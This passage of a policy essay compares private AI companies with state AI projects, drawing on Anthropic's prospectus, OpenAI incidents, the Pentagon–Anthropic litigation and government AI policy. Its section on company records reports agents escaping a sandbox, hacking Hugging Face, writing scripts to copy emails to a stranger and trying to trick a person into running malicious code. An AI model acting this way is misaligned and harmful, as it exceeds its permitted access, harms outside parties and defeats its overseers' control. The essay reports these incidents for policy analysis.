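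Most of that pressure comes from computing. Reuters put Anthropic's spending commitments at more than $500 billion, based on the prospectus, in a report carried by The Business Times as *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion for computing alone. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. It also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a rival developer that rents out spare capacity, up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are running.

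Spread evenly, the two contracts cost about $4 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. Its sales have been growing very fast, so the gap may close quickly, but the company can honour the contracts only if sales keep growing. It has to pay for the computers whether or not it uses them to train a new model.

Anthropic could still afford to pause training for a while, unlike a nearly bankrupt company that could not survive a delay. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but Mowshowitz explains that this was mostly an accounting effect of its rising share price. The business took in $3.9 billion more than it spent, and even before the share sale the company had $131 billion in hand, enough to pay for both contracts for more than two and a half years with no revenue. It could also keep selling its existing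 models during a pause.

As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI systems build their own successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the period when this happens to be the most dangerous.

Ordinary shareholders could not easily force the company to speed up or slow down. Its founders hold a special class of shares that should let them run it for as long as they stay. Together with the employees, they can overrule the trust that the company set up to protect its mission. This arrangement shields the founders from impatient investors, but it also worries people who fear a coup by a chief executive, since hardly anyone could remove the founders if they abused their position.

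### Do the companies correct themselves?

The companies know the risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the company's 335-page prospectus covers them, including the risk that new models will arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and make safe. Companies list many risks in every prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, but few besides Anthropic include human extinction.

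A more charitable interpretation is that this knowledge makes them careful. OpenAI restricted access to the model behind most of the attack, paused training twice and published a long account of its mistakes. Amodei lists sacrifices Anthropic has made, including delaying Mythos, using strict filters against biological weapons, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and getting into a dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees that these were substantial sacrifices.

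The harsher reading is that the companies know the risks and go on regardless. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety the day before the share sale accuses Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence while weakening its own commitments. The economist Oliver Hart signed it, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* His model of private prisons raises much the same worry.

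David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October because he thought AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he blamed their culture more than any missing rule. Robinson is worth listening to because he does not worry much about human extinction, yet he thought OpenAI was failing at ordinary safety.

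A company in a trust dilemma can sincerely ask for a slowdown while it continues to build, so continuing to build does not by itself prove bad faith. Amodei's position fits this description, since Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its competitors do the same, but wants the whole industry to slow down together. A better test of good faith is whether companies keep to the precautions they can take without anyone else's cooperation.

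On that test, OpenAI's record is mixed at best. On 26 August it announced that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI may not have classed the alert as severe. But if the claim is true, the new procedures failed to do their job within a month of being announced. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. This is a fair objection to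 the lawsuit, but a problem found at every major laboratory hardly makes private developers look safer.

Both readings are partly right. The companies spend substantial sums repairing faults after accidents expose them, but they resume building stronger models before anyone can be sure the repairs work. Like the remedies that followed the industrial disasters, these repairs help only if people are still in control after the accident.

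### A record the companies mostly wrote themselves

Most of this evidence exists because companies chose to publish it. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI released its agents' private reasoning and disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing emails to a stranger, though the agent never ran them. No outsider would otherwise have learned of this. Some evidence comes from other sources. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that British government testers saw agents from both companies take unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code.

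The companies have not published everything. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these cases public. Outside critics may also hold back. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic's leaders provide most of the money for AI safety research, which gives researchers a reason not to offend the company.

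A secret state project with the same 80 incidents might have published none of them. The public records would then show 27 failures by the company and none by the state. This bias depends on whether victims are free to speak, as well as on honesty. Hugging Face was free to announce the July attack, but if the agents had escaped from a military laboratory, the government might have asked it to keep quiet. If those agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing could have mistaken the accident for an act of war.

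## What governments did about AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, governments tested, bought and regulated AI, and used it for surveillance, but as far as outsiders know, none trained its own frontier model. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of how a state would build transformative AI, but better evidence of what it would prioritize, since the officials who now deal with AI companies would probably run a state project too.

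### Who took the warnings seriously

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. In December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

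President Trump did not change his position after the break-ins of 2026 or after AI executives asked for a slower pace. He rejected calls for new regulation and prioritized staying ahead of China, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead," he told executives on 29 September. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the industry's warnings of extinction alarmist and wanted the companies to police themselves.

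Some of Trump's officials know about the risks. His AI plan of July 2025 called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and a federal centre tests frontier models for dangers to national security. But officials can know about a danger and still rank it below losing a race. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make other risks easier to address. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that see a rival's victory as a disaster in itself take the fewest precautions. A state project under these officials would probably start with that view of a rival's victory.

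Britain took the warnings more seriously. Its AI Security Institute employs specialists who test frontier models, often before release. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this took over seven hours for one newer model and only ten minutes for an earlier one. Such testing lets government staff learn first-hand how frontier models misbehave, which weakens the claim that only companies know this. But the institute, like the companies, had trouble keeping agents within their instructions. In its July 2026 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

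The institute also cannot stop a release. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but companies still give the institute access voluntarily. The United States has far more legal power over the leading companies, which are nearly all American, but its president does not want to use it to slow them down.

### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

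The Genesis Mission is the closest publicly known equivalent to a large American state AI project. Trump launched it in November 2025 and put the Energy Department, which owns the national laboratories, in charge. The department is to connect its supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train models on that data, and build agents that can test hypotheses and help run experiments. It hopes to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

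The Genesis Mission's early spending was small by the standards of frontier AI. The order that created it provided no money, and the Department of Energy's first large funding announcement, in December 2025, was for a little over $320 million. Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceXAI will cost that much about every three days. The department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 scientific problems to work on. Trump's order called for a first demonstration on at least one such problem within 270 days, or by late August 2026.

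Even if the programme succeeded completely, it would reveal little about how a government would handle AGI, because its main purpose is to speed up science and it relies on companies for much of the AI. It could show whether federal laboratories can run large AI systems competently, but not whether officials would halt a dangerous training run.

The White House's main response to the risks was a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, reached on 29 September 2026. The companies promised stronger internal controls and outside safety audits. An audit could find the kind of fault that OpenAI missed before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the accord gives the government no way to penalize a company that ignores its auditor, so it relies on much the same goodwill as the company pledges that weakened under competition.

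A few days later Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Clayton, and gave it 120 days to report on the risks, the opportunities and the proper role of the federal government. The report is therefore due in early February 2027. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and he has never worked as an AI researcher. Instead of doing its own research, the task force is to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports.

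The Force's charter largely decides in advance what role the government should have. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force will review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and suggest ways to improve the federal response under existing law. Better reporting would be useful, but existing law gives officials no clear way to stop a company from training a model they consider too dangerous.

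### Europe's new powers

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI risks by law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model for itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

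A company earning money at Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026 would face a maximum fine of just under $1 billion. That is small next to Anthropic's cash reserves, so the power to close a market of 450 million people probably matters more. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge how well it uses them.

The duties mainly apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a developer that kept its best system for internal research might escape most of them. The Act also exempts AI that is solely for military or national security purposes. A European government could therefore build a secret military AGI without having to meet the standards it imposes on companies, much as the United States long exempted its nuclear weapons plants.

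### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

The clearest case of a government using force against an AI company is well documented because both sides had to give their evidence in court. This account follows the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats most of these facts as undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company had passed an 18-month security vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban was only contractual, since Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude nor block a request.

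In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on its use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

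Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He said he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, unless it accepted the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to designate the company as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

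Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and forbade every contractor, supplier and partner of the armed forces to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two separate laws.

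The government never carried out its threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. The threat still matters because it implied that the company was indispensable, shortly before Hegseth labeled it a danger. The day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April the government was discussing how it could use the company's Mythos model.

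### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and it won in one and lost in the other.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to pose the risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
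| The Pentagon's procedural errors | Harmful | Harmless |
| Result | Blocks one designation and the wider boycott | Upholds the other designation |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth announced the decision. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. But Lin rejected the company's claim that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

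The appeals court in Washington split 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that deliberately training Claude to refuse some tasks, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulating how the product works. He accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but he thought they made no difference under this law. The dissenting judge would have required malice, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

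The majority relied partly on two incidents that Steptoe describes. Claude had refused to answer researchers at the CDC, and Anthropic had reportedly said that a planned operation would break its terms. Both incidents look weaker in the California record. The CDC researchers were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out. The report that Anthropic objected to the operation came from an unnamed executive's comment to another supplier, and before the designation Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

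The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but the designation that failed in California and the related orders remain blocked, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

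### Military policy or punishment

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the laws on surveillance and weapons, but nobody elected Amodei. Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain whether its product will work when they need it. Michael told the court that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. If accurate, that would have been an absurd way to run a battle. The principle also matters beyond this case, because a company that could overrule the armed forces would itself be dangerous.

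Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Lin accepted that it could choose another supplier. The democratic argument therefore justifies ending the contract, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but not barring an aircraft maker from using Claude for its payroll. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, called the designation a "sham process". They warned that it would discourage other developers from adopting safeguards and let future governments punish any company that fell out of favour.

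On the evidence so far, the government had a reasonable complaint and used it to punish a critic. This counts against a state project because one of Anthropic's objections was about safety. Anthropic thought its model was unfit for a lethal task, and the government, its customer, tried to force it to withdraw that judgement. In a state project, Hegseth could have dismissed whoever objected, and there might have been no court case to make the dispute public.

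Private ownership protected Anthropic better than it protected the public. The company kept its limits and still sold its shares successfully in November. But the Pentagon was already dealing with other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of its break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater". If he was right, Anthropic's refusal changed which model the armed forces would use but did little to limit what they could do with it.

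### Surveillance, and how Beijing steers its companies

Governments have used AI to watch people for years. In Xinjiang, in western China, police ran a system that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to pick out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's phone app in 2019 and found that it flagged lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on software for monitoring protests in Western countries, apparently for Chinese security services.

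Democracies also use AI to monitor people. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so it could cancel their visas. American immigration officers have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a stranger's face with government databases. The immigration agency also gave the software company Palantir a contract of about $30 million for a system to help it choose and track people for deportation.

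None of these tools requires anything like AGI, and American courts can still limit how officials use them. But they make Anthropic's worry about domestic surveillance hard to dismiss as science fiction. They are also direct evidence about misuse by those in charge, the one kind of botch for which states have a longer AI record than companies. The record in Xinjiang is much worse than anything in the United States, as one would expect from the argument about checks on rulers.

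Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies, but the state can direct them. Since 2023 a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values". Under the accompanying technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it ought not to answer. State bodies hold 1% "golden shares", which can come with a board seat, in some subsidiaries of technology companies. Officials have also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading developer, delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips.

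The Chinese government controls AI closely, but most of that control serves political censorship and industrial policy. A model could refuse every forbidden question about the Communist Party and still deceive its developers. A safety framework that Chinese officials published in September 2025 does mention the larger danger of losing control of AI, and they could act on it quickly because they already decide which models may reach the public. But a Chinese company can hardly refuse an order as Anthropic did, or sue afterwards, so safety depends on what the leadership wants.

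### Who should own the companies

By 2026 the argument in the United States had moved from how to regulate AI companies to whether the public should own them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law that would give the public a 50% stake in them. At the price investors paid in November, half of Anthropic alone would be worth $750 billion. The proposal is based on the assumptions that private owners are more likely than governments to cause harm and that the public's representatives would use their shares to restrain them. But if founders kept special voting shares, as at Anthropic, the public could own half the company and have little say in how it is run. A government with a share in the profits might also regulate the company less strictly.

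The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (a different Sanders) make a narrower proposal, that the government should turn failed AI companies into national laboratories. This assumes that scientists with a public mission and no investors would take more care than a company that has to keep selling. The government would avoid a fight with a healthy industry and would get trained staff and working computers. But Hanford also had a public mission, and it still carried out the Green Run. The government would also step in only after a company had run out of money, which might be long after the company had done the damage.

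Ackerman has called for nationalising AI outright. This would make a botch less likely only if the profit motive is more dangerous than the motives that would replace it. The government of 2026 weakens the case for nationalisation, since its president wanted to go faster and its defence secretary wanted fewer restrictions. Supporters of nationalisation could fairly reply that an elected government can be voted out, but the next government would inherit the AI too.

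Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to public ownership. He has long defended what he calls permissionless innovation, the idea that people should be free to try new technologies without official approval unless there is strong evidence of harm. For AI, this assumes that mistakes will be small enough for companies to correct as they go, and that officials would be clumsier than the companies. Both assumptions are plausible for today's products, but people who fear losing control of AI reject the first.

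Michael also opposes nationalisation, although he fought to free the Pentagon from Anthropic's limits on use. These positions are compatible because the Pentagon can get most of what it wants through contracts while investors pay for the research. His position rests on the assumption that companies are better at building AI and that officials can be trusted to decide how to use it. It would combine some of the risks of private development and government control, because companies would still race one another to build AI but could no longer limit its use.
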